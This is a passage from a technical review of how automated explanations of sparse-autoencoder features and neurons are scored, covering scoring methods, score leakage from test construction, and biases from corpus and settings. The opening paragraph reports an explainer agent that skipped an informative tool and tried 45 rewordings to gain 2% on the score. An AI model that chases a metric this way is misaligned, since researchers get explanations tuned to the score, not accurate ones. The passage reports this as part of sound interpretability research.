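The agent's most distinctive tool was amplifying a feature, which can reveal the feature's effect on the output. The agent rarely used this tool and had little reason to, because describing that effect does not raise detection or fuzzing scores. On one feature, the agent tested four theories, then tried 45 rewordings of the explanation in pursuit of a 2% gain.

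An explanation may also fail because of the feature rather than the explainer. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool that helps researchers tell these causes apart. It shows explanations from three explainers and their scores on three metrics, and treats agreement among them as a sign of reliability. A person then labels some of the features, and a classifier extends the labels to the rest. If the explanations omit a pattern that the activating texts share, such as a word ending or a topic, the problem lies in the explainer. If the texts have no coherent pattern, or two features divide one concept arbitrarily, the problem lies in the SAE and a better prompt will not help. A person makes the final judgement because language models can agree by making the same mistakes.

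### Several meanings behind one explanation

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* argues that many features that seem to have one meaning actually have several. The study covered more than 600 SAEs and ranked each one's features by dominance, the average share of a token's total activation that comes from the feature. A language model then used a feature's explanation to order three examples by activation. It ordered all three correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 17% for guessing.

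The paper takes the gap as evidence that the most influential features are also the most likely to mix concepts. On its own, this evidence is weak because the gap is small and ranking accuracy doesn't measure how many meanings a feature has. An experiment on 210 SAEs trained on synthetic data is more convincing because the researchers knew the true concepts. It also found that the most dominant features were more likely than the others to mix concepts.

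The paper also describes a hypothetical feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which helps show why such units invite umbrella explanations. Suppose the two are equally common among the activating texts. "Mentions of Socrates" covers half of them, for a detection score of about 0.75. "Names of famous people and places" covers all of them and scores 0.95 even if it also fits one random text in ten. Naming both triggers would be accurate and score close to 1, but Paulo and colleagues' prompt discourages that answer by asking for a short summary and forbidding "lists of possible interpretations". A high score for the accurate explanation would still not show that the feature has one meaning.

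SAE training can create such features. According to *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), an SAE with limited size and few active features reconstructs activations better if it merges concepts that often occur together. If two concepts nearly always appear in the same texts, one shared feature can reconstruct the activations nearly as well as two separate ones. An explainer that sees only texts containing both concepts can't tell which one activates the feature.

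Some features that appear to mix concepts are less of a problem because they respond to a single word with several senses. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that 18–32% of the active features in each layer of GPT-2 SAEs fail to separate different senses of the same word, and that a dictionary four times as large does no better. If a feature responds to "cell" in both biology and prisons, "the word 'cell'" is a precise explanation, and calling the feature polysemantic would be misleading. But one of these features has no such simple explanation, since it responds about equally to 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "dance".

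An alternative is to write several explanations for each unit. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) groups a unit's activating texts by similarity and labels each group separately. *NeuronScope* does something similar with agents and finds an average of about 2 to 5.5 concepts per neuron, depending on the model and layer. These counts are for neurons, not SAE features, and depend on the grouping method. In PRISM, the researcher chooses the number of groups in advance.

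### What a unit does to the output

Nearly all the scores discussed so far concern the texts that activate a unit. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. The inputs that activate this feature have no simple description, and its explanation had a detection score of only 0.6. Paulo and colleagues call such units output features and devised intervention scoring for them.

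The explainer sees which next tokens become more likely when researchers amplify the feature, and it writes an explanation z of the effect. The subject model then continues a set of prompts with and without the amplification, and the score is

S = 𝔼[log p(z | amplified text)] − 𝔼[log p(z | normal text)]

Here p is the probability that another language model assigns to the explanation after reading the text. If amplification makes the explanation e times (about 2.7 times) as probable in every case, the score is 1. A strong enough intervention could force the model to repeat one word, which would be trivial to explain. The researchers therefore compare features only at equal intervention strength, measured by how far the intervention shifts the model's next-token probabilities.

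In one of the model's later layers, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Each feature had two explanations, one of its input for fuzzing and one of its output for intervention scoring. So the result suggests that some features with poor input explanations have good output explanations, but it does not show that an explanation with a high fuzzing score is bad at predicting effects.

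Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested that more directly. They amplified a feature and two random others, and asked a language model which of the three sets of generated text matched the feature's explanation. Explanations written from activating texts were right 49% of the time for the Gemma-2 features mentioned above, where guessing gives 33%. The team also tried two ways of writing explanations from the output:

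- VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores, and the explainer summarises the tokens at the top and bottom of the list.
- TokenChange amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts, and the explainer summarises the tokens whose scores change most.

These explanations were right 57% and 55% of the time, but they were worse at describing what activates the feature. The same trade-off appeared for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, even when the input explanations were the ones Choi and colleagues had selected by simulation score. Combining the two kinds of evidence gave the best results overall. For instance, one feature activates on text about business and competition and promotes the word "war", as in "trade war" or "bidding war", so describing only what activates it or only what it promotes would be misleading.

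Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give a theoretical reason, in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, why activations cannot determine a feature's effect. An intervention can push a model's activations into a state that no natural text produces, so two models could behave identically on all the observed text and still respond differently to the intervention. No statistic computed from that text can therefore determine the response in general. In one of their examples, removing the feature most strongly associated with the answer "Turkish" barely changed the answer's probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.35 to 0.40. Activations can still be useful evidence, as they were for choosing neurons in GPT-2 XL.

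Defenders of the usual scores can reply that these scores were never meant to measure effects. Oikarinen and colleagues define the goal of an input-based explanation as approximating the function from input to activation, and they treat output-based explanations as a separate type. By that standard, an explanation succeeds if it correctly says when a feature is active, regardless of how the feature affects the output. The reply is fair, and accepting it lowers the audit's failure rate from 38% to 24%, because seven explanations failed for ignoring the output. But it doesn't apply to the explanations in Huang and colleagues' sentence test, which were wrong about the activations themselves.

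The distinction matters most to people who use explanations to control a model. In the audit, delphi's explanation of one feature described its inputs and got a detection score of 85.5%, while a human explanation scored 55% for saying that the feature predicts words about applications. Someone who wanted to steer the model would need the human explanation. *ADAG* (2026) therefore describes both the text that activates each unit and the continuations the unit promotes or suppresses, in two separate descriptions. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) applies the same idea to image models, explaining a feature by amplifying it instead of collecting the images that activate it most.

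## How much of a score comes from the test items and settings

Earlier sections compared scores with guessing, which gives 0.5 for detection and fuzzing and about 0 for simulation. That baseline is right only if the explanation is the scorer's only clue to the answers. The way researchers build a test can also reveal answers, and the choice of corpus, excerpts or explainer can change a score even when the unit stays the same. A fuzzing score of 0.84 may therefore depend less on the explanation than it seems to.

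### Counting the marks in fuzzing tests

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, measures how much of a score comes from the test items and settings by using explanation-free rules. These rules ignore the explanation and the words of the text. They can use only how researchers built a test item: the positions of its tokens, which tokens carry marks, and which excerpt each token belongs to. Chen counts a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best explanation-free rule on the same items, and if the scorer no longer beats that rule when given a shuffled explanation.

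The simplest rule is to count marks, so in fuzzing, activating and non-activating passages should have about the same number. Neuronpedia's code is meant to ensure this, but it counts active tokens in two different ways. In an activating passage, it marks only the tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. The number it marks in a non-activating passage is the average number of tokens with any activation at all, rounded up.

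Suppose the "stop" feature has an activation of 3 on "stop" and 0.5 on each of the next two tokens. Because 0.5 is less than 30% of 3, the code marks one token in each activating passage, but it marks three in each non-activating passage. Anyone who knows this can sort the passages by counting the marked tokens, without reading the text.

Chen tested a rule that rejects every passage with the number of marks used for non-activating passages. The test covered 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, for 500 random features from an SAE for GPT-2 small. A typical run has 20 activating and 5 non-activating passages. The stored runs leave out the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the code. Activating passages had 1.9 marks on average, and non-activating ones had 3.6. The rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations.

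The rule has one advantage over a language model: Chen gives it the non-activating number. Another rule doesn't use that number and accepts any passage with fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the run. It reached 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On 27 runs for Gemma-2 2B, it reached 0.837 compared with 0.794, but 27 runs are too few to show which is better.

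The positions of the marks also reveal answers. Neuronpedia's code resets its random number generator before marking each non-activating passage, so the marks keep falling in the same places and rarely on the centre token. Accepting every passage with a marked centre token scores 0.979. The current version of EleutherAI's delphi library always marks one fixed position in non-activating passages. Rejecting every passage with a mark there scores 0.978 on items that Chen built with the same method.

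### Guessing the centre token

Neuronpedia stores its GPT-2 examples as 17-token windows cut around the feature's strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token in 91.3% of the activating windows. This matters if someone uses the windows for simulation.

Imagine 25 such windows for the "stop" feature, 20 of them with an equally active "stop" in ninth place and 5 with no activity. A rule that predicts 1 for every ninth token and 0 elsewhere makes 20 correct detections, 5 false alarms and 400 correct rejections, and misses nothing. By the formula for on-off correlations given earlier, it scores

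r = (20 × 400) / √(25 × 20 × 405 × 400) ≈ 0.89

The same rule averaged 0.732 on the 500 real features. It scored lower than in the example because some windows peak elsewhere and neighbouring tokens are often active too. It still beat both simulators that Chen ran on these windows with real explanations. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.386, and Jev, a commercial model that chooses among stated answers instead of writing text, averaged 0.478.

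The problem depends on how researchers cut the windows. The Gemma runs use 127-token windows in which the peak can fall anywhere, and guessing that the peak is at the centre scores 0.003.

### Telling top excerpts from random ones

OpenAI's top-and-random test is less informative about individual tokens, and a predictor can raise its score just by knowing which excerpts are active. Chen measured this effect on 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's release by predicting each excerpt's true average activation for every token in it. This predictor scored 0.288 on average, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

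No predictor that treats all tokens of an excerpt alike can score above 0.288. Reaching that score requires the true activations, so no scorer could use this method. A cruder rule comes fairly close, at 0.227. It predicts 1 for each neuron's five top excerpts, which OpenAI's files list first, and 0 for the rest. GPT-4 did not see this order, so the rule's score shows what is possible with the data, not what GPT-4 did.

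Chen splits the correlation r into a part earned within excerpts and a part earned between them:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation after subtracting each excerpt's average from its tokens, and r_b is the correlation between the true and predicted averages. η² is the share of variation in the true activations that lies between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for the predicted activations. The ceiling of 0.288 is the average value of η.

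With GPT-4's average values, r_w = 0.143 and η̂ = 0.296, the first term is about 0.13, which is most of its 0.160 score. GPT-4's low score therefore came mainly from telling tokens apart within an excerpt. The split matters more when comparing simulators. Jev scored 0.197 on the same neurons and explanations, but 0.027 of its 0.037 lead came from telling excerpts apart. Someone who saw only the two totals might wrongly conclude that Jev is much better at picking out the right words.

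### Whether scorers use these cues

A rule that uses the cue and ignores the explanation can beat a scorer that doesn't use the cue, so Chen checked the stored fuzzing runs of two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for signs that they used it. A scorer that followed the number of marks would reject more of the activating passages that have the same number of marks as non-activating passages, and neither model did. But Gemini accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the centre token had no mark. Those passages may be harder to judge, but Llama's acceptance rate fell by only about 4 points on the same passages, which could be chance. So Gemini probably relied on the centre mark to some extent.

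Chen also removed the cues by giving each non-activating passage the marks of an activating one. The scores of both mark rules fell to about 0.5, as expected. Llama 3.1 70B had scored 0.861 on the original items, and its score changed by only 0.001, so the marks had not inflated the score, at least for this scorer.

For simulation, Chen cut new 64-token windows from web text for 49 of the GPT-2 features, with the peak at a random position. Half of the windows activate the feature and half are random.

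| Average correlation on the new windows | Real explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |

Always guessing the centre scores 0.003 on these windows, so both simulators must have used the explanations. This is good evidence that simulation can measure something about an explanation when the items are clean. But the inactive windows are random text, so the result doesn't show that the explanations were precise.

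Jev's average had been higher on the stored windows, at 0.478. This seems to be due mainly to window length rather than the centred peaks. When Chen varied the two separately, scores were 0.084 higher with 17 tokens than with 64, while centring changed them by only 0.006. A longer window gives the simulator more chances to produce false positives, which may explain the effect of length. A threshold such as 0.8 is not equivalent in two tests that cut their text differently.

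None of this shows that published rankings are wrong. Jev's scores ranked the 49 features fairly similarly on the stored and new windows (Spearman correlation 0.73), and a test Chen specified in advance found no evidence that the centred windows distorted the ranking. But the test may have little power. When Chen planted a centre cue in half of the features as a check, the cue raised scores but hardly reordered the features, so it is unclear whether the test would detect a real distortion.

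The cues are a bigger problem when researchers train a scorer on such items. Chen trained a small model to predict activations on the stored windows, and it scored 0.526 on features it had not seen. An identical model trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% of that. The model trained with explanations fell to 0.193 on the new windows.

### Corpus, excerpts, explainer and wording

Even on a test without cues, scores depend on choices unrelated to the unit. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben and colleagues) varies four of them, with four corpora, five random draws of activating excerpts, two explainers and three paraphrases of each explanation. It compares their effects with that of the SAE's design, across three SAE designs for the small research model Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B. The table gives each choice's share of the variance.

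| Score and model | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pythia | 38% | 50% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Simulation, Apertus | 39% | 47% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Detection, Pythia | 60% | 20% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| Detection, Apertus | 46% | 17% | 9% | 13% | 15% |
| Fuzzing, Pythia | 48% | 11% | 11% | 29% | 0% |
| Fuzzing, Apertus | 29% | 8% | 6% | 57% | 0% |

The paper's main claim, that the four pipeline choices together outweigh SAE design on every score, is true. Corpus and draw account for most of the pipeline's share, while the explainer's share never exceeds 11%. For detection on Apertus-8B, SAE design matters more than either the explainer or the wording. The shares add up to 100% and leave out differences between features, so they show the relative sizes of the five effects but not their absolute sizes.

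The paper's text also doesn't always match its tables. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the text gives the share of variance due to the draw as 59% and the share due to SAE design as "less than 7%", but the table has 50% and 2%. The text describes all differences between SAE designs on Apertus-8B as small, but the table of averages has detection scores of 0.700 for one design and 0.619 for another. If the groups were of similar size, that gap is roughly 0.7 standard deviations, a medium to large effect on the paper's own scale.

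The effect of the draw deserves a closer look, because it is the most surprising. Each draw takes 10 excerpts at random from a feature's 100 most activating ones. One feature got nearly the same explanation in all five draws, along the lines of "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", yet its simulation scores ran from −0.18 to 0.73. Its detection score was 0.65 every time. Random choice of excerpts could produce such swings for one feature, but they should cancel out over many features, and they do not:

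| Average simulation score | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| First draw | 0.206 | 0.151 |
| Second draw | 0.273 | 0.205 |
| Third draw | 0.522 | 0.459 |
| Fourth draw | 0.081 | 0.085 |
| Fifth draw | −0.124 | −0.128 |

With 239 features, the Pythia averages should vary by only about 0.02 from one draw to the next, but they vary by up to 0.65. The two models also follow almost the same pattern, although they share no features. Something in how the pipeline built each draw, perhaps the order of the excerpts, probably caused much of the difference. If so, the share of 50% overstates how much the random choice of excerpts matters in other pipelines. This effect would also be another case of test items influencing a score, though no one set out to study it.

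The rankings of individual features are less exposed to this problem, since a shift that moved all scores equally would not change them. But the ten features with the highest simulation scores overlapped between two draws no more than expected by chance. For detection, the overlap was twice the chance level on Pythia-160M and at chance on Apertus-8B. In Chen's data, too, ten windows per feature were too few to choose reliably between explanations. For 49 features with two or more explanations each, the best explanation differed between the stored and new windows 29% of the time, but it differed about as often between two halves of the same set.

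Changing the corpus also changed the rankings. Some change is reasonable, because a feature may respond to one thing in computer code and another in encyclopedia articles, and the explainer wrote a new explanation for each corpus. Domain differences are a less convincing reason for the rankings to change between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of text.

Detection was the most stable score when only the explainer changed, with intraclass correlations of 0.75 and 0.85 on the two models. This correlation is 1 if every feature keeps its score and near 0 if features have no stable differences. Simulation (0.86 and 0.93) and detection (0.82 and 0.93) were both stable across paraphrases, but fuzzing was not (0.24 and 0.27), and the paper advises against relying on fuzzing alone. However, the paper's fuzzing scores averaged only about 0.55 on Pythia-160M and 0.52 on Apertus-8B,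 close to chance, whereas Paulo and colleagues reported a median of 0.76. A scorer that is nearly guessing cannot rank features consistently, so this result may not carry over to pipelines where fuzzing scores are well above chance.

### Limiting explanations to ten words

GPT-4o-mini tends to write longer explanations than Gemini Flash, the other explainer in these experiments. To check whether length explained the differences between them, van der Ben and colleagues also ran both with a ten-word limit. According to the paper's text, the limit lowered simulation and detection scores on Apertus-8B and had minimal effect on Pythia-160M, but according to the figure caption, it lowered simulation scores and had minimal effect on detection and fuzzing. It is safe to conclude that the limit lowered simulation scores on Apertus-8B, but its effect on detection is uncertain.

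A score may fall under a word limit because the explainer had to drop a condition that mattered, or because it dropped examples that helped the scorer guess what a vague phrase covers. The experiment does not separate these causes. The accurate explanation of the "stop" feature fits easily into ten words, but an explanation of a feature with several triggers may not, and the explainer then tends to name only one trigger or use an umbrella term. Papers that compare explainers should therefore use the same limit for all of them and report it.

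### Features of untrained models

High scores can also mislead when every explanation is accurate, if readers take them as a sign that an SAE has found something the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on models that had learned nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

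- the trained model;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input, and the matching output weights;
- the model as it was before training;
- a control, which is the trained model with fresh random noise in place of a token's embedding each time the token occurs.

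Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 features from each SAE and scored the explanations, mainly by fuzzing. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped in every layer tested, and the control scored close to chance. The scores for the two versions differed more on small models. That fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

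The control helps explain why random models score well. A random model still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature that is active only on "stop". "The word 'stop'" is then a correct explanation, and its high score is justified. When a word's embedding changes with every occurrence, no such feature exists. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, while features of the randomised models stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

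The result shows that a high average can come from simple features that are easy to describe, and that the average hides a real difference between trained and random models. It isn't evidence that the scores misjudge explanations, but someone comparing two dictionaries could mistake more single-word features for greater insight into the model.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is on a token, and a decoder, which holds each feature's direction. They trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions on 500 million tokens of activations from models including Gemma-2 2B. The first version freezes the decoder's directions at their random starting values. The second trains these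 directions but keeps each one's cosine similarity to its starting value at 0.8 or above. The third freezes the encoder's directions at random values and trains only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The restricted versions scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. That comparison comes from a single training run. The two were also close on two other common tests, with the restricted versions scoring 0.69 against 0.72 for finding known concepts with single features and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model.

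How damaging this is depends on which parts are random. An explanation score uses only a feature's activations, and an encoder trained with a random decoder still learns when each feature should be active. In the second version, a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction that training favours, so this version is far from random. The fixed encoder is the fairest control for explanation scores, because chance largely determines which texts activate each of its features. But the language model is still trained, and texts that lie far along any direction in its activations may be similar enough to describe well.

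In a second experiment in the same paper, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. The SAEs found almost exclusively the most common features. An explanation score cannot reveal this kind of failure because it covers only the features an SAE has.

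### Comparing dictionaries with SAEBench

These results matter most for SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for comparing SAEs, which includes an automated interpretability score. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this score to check that a new term in SAE training does no harm. The term discourages feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for words starting with S may stay inactive on "short". Jin and colleagues sampled 128 features from each SAE. A language model explained each feature from 15 examples, and GPT-5-mini used the explanation to predict whether the feature would be active on 15 others. The scores did not change significantly, and Jin and colleagues conclude that their method preserves interpretability.

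SAEBench's test avoids some of the problems above. Its scorer judges whole unmarked passages, as in detection, so there are no marks to count. The passages have centred peaks, but the scorer does not have to say where the feature is active. Jin and colleagues found that the judge matched human answers 97.3% of the time and that its scores correlated with GPT-5's at 0.81 to 0.94. This is good evidence that the choice of judge matters little, but these checks could not detect a problem with the test items, because all the judges saw the same ones.

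The unchanged score supports the conclusion less strongly than it appears to. On a similar SAE for the same layer of the same model, replacing learned parts with random ones lowered the score by only about 0.03, so the score could stay level even if what the SAE has learned changed a lot. Sampling error is nearly as large as that drop. If scores vary between features with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two averages, each over 128 features, is uncertain by about 0.025 either way.

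The score may also miss the improvement that Jin and colleagues set out to make, which was to close holes in features. If a feature responds to words starting with S except "short", the explanation "words starting with S" is slightly too broad. Random passages will rarely contain "short" without some other word starting with S, so closing the hole would barely raise the score. Jin and colleagues' separate measure of absorption did improve.

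Chen partly checked one published comparison, in which Paulo and colleagues reported a median fuzzing score of 0.76 for an SAE with 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B and 0.73 for one with 16,000. The mark-counting rule does 0.028 worse on the larger SAE, so a scorer that followed this cue would have narrowed the gap. Chen also rescored both SAEs with Llama 3.1 70B. With the original marks, the gap was −0.025, in favour of the smaller SAE, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. Removing the cues changed the gap by only 0.004. The cues do not seem to have produced the larger SAE's published advantage, but the rescoring did not reproduce that advantage.

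Dictionary comparisons would be easier to trust if researchers adopted the checks these papers propose. Chen recommends reporting the best explanation-free rule beside every score, van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring on several draws, and Heap and colleagues recommend including a randomised model. The random baseline is probably the most useful of these for SAEBench, because it gives researchers a realistic low score to compare against. If a partly random SAE scores 0.87, a new design that scores 0.89 is only a small improvement, even though both are well above 0.5.

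### Scoring features without explanations

Paulo and Belrose respond by leaving the explanation out. Their intruder test, described earlier, scores a feature by how reliably a model or person can find the one passage that does not activate it. An explainer therefore cannot lower the score by missing a pattern or raise it through wording, which makes the test attractive for comparing dictionaries.

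Intruder detection removes only some of the sources of variation. The score still depends on the corpus and on which passages the researchers draw, and these mattered far more than the explainer in the experiments above. The number and positions of the marks in the passages also need to match, or the intruder will stand out because of its marks. Single-word features from an untrained model would presumably score very well.

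The test also gives each feature a single score that doesn't depend on its explanation, so researchers can use it to decide whether a feature is worth explaining, but not to choose between explanations.

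## Scores designed to penalise overly general explanations

Small random samples rarely contain texts that fit an overly broad explanation but do not activate the unit. Researchers have therefore tried using much larger random samples, searching for texts that resemble the activating ones, and having a model write texts from the explanation. All three methods lower the scores of explanations that are too broad, but using model-written texts also gives high scores to explanations that are too narrow.

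### Scoring enough random text

The simplest fix is to keep using random text, but much more of it. On the full million texts of the earlier example, "'stop' after 'don't'" scores well above "the word 'stop'" on correlation, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve. To compute this area, researchers rank the texts by how confident the scorer is that each activates the feature, then average the precision over all levels of recall. "The word 'stop'" gets an area of 0.1, because only a tenth of the texts it picks out activate the feature. The narrow explanation gets 0.6, because its precision is 1 for the 60% of activating texts it covers and almost 0 for the rest. Guessing gets 0.0001, the share of texts that activate the feature.

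Computing the subject model's activations is cheap, but the scorer has to judge every text. If a feature is active on one text in 10,000, a random sample needs about 500,000 texts to include 50 that activate it. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the price of GPT-4o mini as $0.15 per million input tokens. At that price and EleutherAI's 145 prompt tokens per passage, scoring one explanation would cost about $11, and scoring 100,000 would cost about $1.1 million.

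Researchers can avoid most of this cost by oversampling activating texts and weighting the results, as described earlier, but the random sample must still be large. For "the word 'stop'", about 11,000 random texts would contain ten false alarms on average, enough to estimate their total number to within roughly 30%. That takes 1.6 million tokens, or $0.24 per explanation, nearly 40 times what Paulo and colleagues estimated for detection. This is affordable for a few hundred important features but not for millions.

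### Hard negatives

A hard negative is a non-activating text chosen because it resembles activating ones. Hard negatives let a small test include many texts on which an overly general explanation is likely to fail. The table shows the balanced accuracy of four explanations of the "stop" feature when other uses of "stop", such as "bus stop", replace some or all of the 100 random negatives.

| Explanation | All random | Half random, half hard | All hard |
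|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the word "stop" | 0.9995 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Korean text | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The generic explanation, "the word 'stop'", scores lower than the narrow one once more than 40% of the negatives are hard. When all the negatives are hard, it scores no better than "Korean text", which is unrelated to the feature. That penalty is too harsh, since the generic explanation does find every activating text. A mix of random and hard negatives gives all four explanations different scores.

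EleutherAI's delphi library can search for similar passages. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) instead uses the SAE to find texts on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. In a large dictionary, the neighbour of the "stop" feature might respond to "stop" in commands.

Delisle and Tan tested 100 random features from an SAE for each of eight models. Qwen2.5-32B wrote the explanations and Mistral Small used them to judge texts, and then the two swapped roles. For each feature, the judge was given up to 50 activating texts, 50 random inactive ones and 50 harder inactive ones. The score is the AUC, as in surprisal and embedding scoring, so guessing gives 0.5.

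| Subject model | Qwen explains, random | Qwen explains, hard | Mistral explains, random | Mistral explains, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
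| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

Hard negatives remove 30% to 40% of the explanations' advantage over guessing. They also change comparisons between models. With Qwen as the explainer, Gemma-2-9B's features score 0.08 higher than GPT-2's when the negatives are random, but the two are level when the negatives are hard.

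The choice of negatives also affects one of the paper's own results. In several models, a few extremely large activations make one direction account for nearly all the variance, and ordinary SAEs use features to reconstruct it. Delisle and Tan remove this direction before training the SAE, then score the 100 features whose removal most harms the model's predictions. With Mistral as the explainer and random negatives, removing the direction raises these features' average score from 0.586 to 0.699 on Qwen-2.5-7B and from 0.665 to 0.715 on GPT-2. With hard negatives, the scores barely change (0.625 to 0.621, and 0.629 to 0.619). When Qwen writes the explanations, however, the gains remain large even with hard negatives, so it is unclear how much removing the direction improves the explanations.

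The lower scores probably have other causes besides generic explanations. A judge is more likely to misapply even an accurate explanation when the texts are similar. These negatives are also similar to the feature's activating texts, but they don't necessarily fit the explanation. If the neighbouring feature responds to "keep going", its texts may not contain "stop", and a judge that applies the explanation "the word 'stop'" correctly will reject them.

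### Texts written from the explanation

Generation-based scores use texts that a model writes from the explanation, as in the sentence tests of Huang and colleagues and Gur-Arieh and colleagues. An early example is SASC ("summarize and score"), which Singh, Hsu and colleagues introduced in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (2023). SASC takes the unit's average response to texts written from the explanation, subtracts its average response to unrelated texts, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the unit's responses.

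Suppose the "stop" feature has an activation of 3 whenever it is active, and one in ten texts written from "the word 'stop'" contains "don't stop" or "won't stop". The average activation across all texts written from that explanation is then 0.3, compared with 3 for texts written from "'stop' after 'don't'", so the narrow explanation scores ten times as high. SASC can even score a narrow explanation above an accurate one. If the feature's activation were 4 on "don't stop" and 2 on "won't stop", the narrow explanation would average 4, while the accurate one would average 3 if its texts used both phrases equally.

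Clarity, one of the four measures in *FADE*, uses the order of the activations instead of their size:

clarity = |2 · AUC − 1|

Here AUC is the chance that a text written from the explanation activates the unit more strongly than a random natural text. Puri and colleagues compare against natural text because a model told to avoid a concept may write unnatural text.

For a rare feature, clarity has a simple meaning. If a share p of the generated texts activates the feature and almost no random text does, then AUC = p + ½(1 − p), counting ties as half, and clarity equals p. It is therefore the explanation's precision on generated text, about 0.1 for "the word 'stop'" and 1 for the narrow explanation. (The formula printed in the paper counts only strict wins. Taken literally, it would give a perfect score to an explanation whose texts never activate the feature, so the software presumably counts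 ties in the usual way.)

Puri and colleagues found a real feature much like the "stop" example. It responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but the explainer described it as "belt". This explanation scored high on the two measures based on natural text but low on clarity, because most sentences about belts do not activate the feature.

Generated texts cannot show what an explanation leaves out. An explanation that gave only one exact sentence known to activate the unit would get a clarity score of nearly 1. Precision, which is similar to clarity, failed the Missing Labels test of Oikarinen and colleagues for the same reason.

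The score also depends on what the model tends to write. If half of its sentences about "stop" used "don't stop", the generic explanation would get 0.5 instead of 0.1. The vague explanation "'stop' used emphatically" fits both "Stop right there!" and "Don't stop now!", but it passes only if the model writes the second.

Boggust and colleagues, who use both kinds of score in *Semantic Regexes*, say that slightly broad explanations still do well on detection and fuzzing, while slightly narrow ones still do well on clarity. For a rare feature, even explanations that are much too broad do well on detection with random negatives, as the "stop" example showed.

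### Boundary prompts

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use DAFI, an agent that explains both what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output. Following earlier work by Ma and colleagues, they also have a model write two groups of prompts for each explanation. The first group should activate the feature. The second group, called boundary prompts, is closely related but falls just outside the explanation, so it should not. Activation coverage (A) is the share of the first group that activates the feature, and boundary rejection (B) is the share of the second group that does not. The input score is their harmonic mean, 2AB / (A + B).

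The explanation "the word 'stop'" has coverage of about 0.1. Its boundary prompts might use "pause" or "halt", and the feature activates on none of them, so B is 1 and the score is 0.18. The narrower explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" has coverage of 1. If one in five of its boundary prompts contains "won't stop", B is 0.8 and the score is 0.89. If the model generates no prompts with "won't stop", the score is 1.

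Coverage therefore detects explanations that are too broad, and boundary rejection detects those that are too narrow. If a boundary prompt activates the feature, the feature responds to something the explanation excludes. Liu and colleagues' agent, however, treats low boundary rejection as a sign that the explanation covers too much, and adds exclusions. This could raise the score without fixing the problem. If the explanation became "'stop' after 'don't', but not in commands", the model might write its boundary prompts about commands. The feature would not activate on them, but the explanation would still leave out "won't stop".

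DAFI's explanations scored higher than those of SAGE, an earlier agent, on 100 features of Gemma-2 2B (20 from an SAE at each of five layers).

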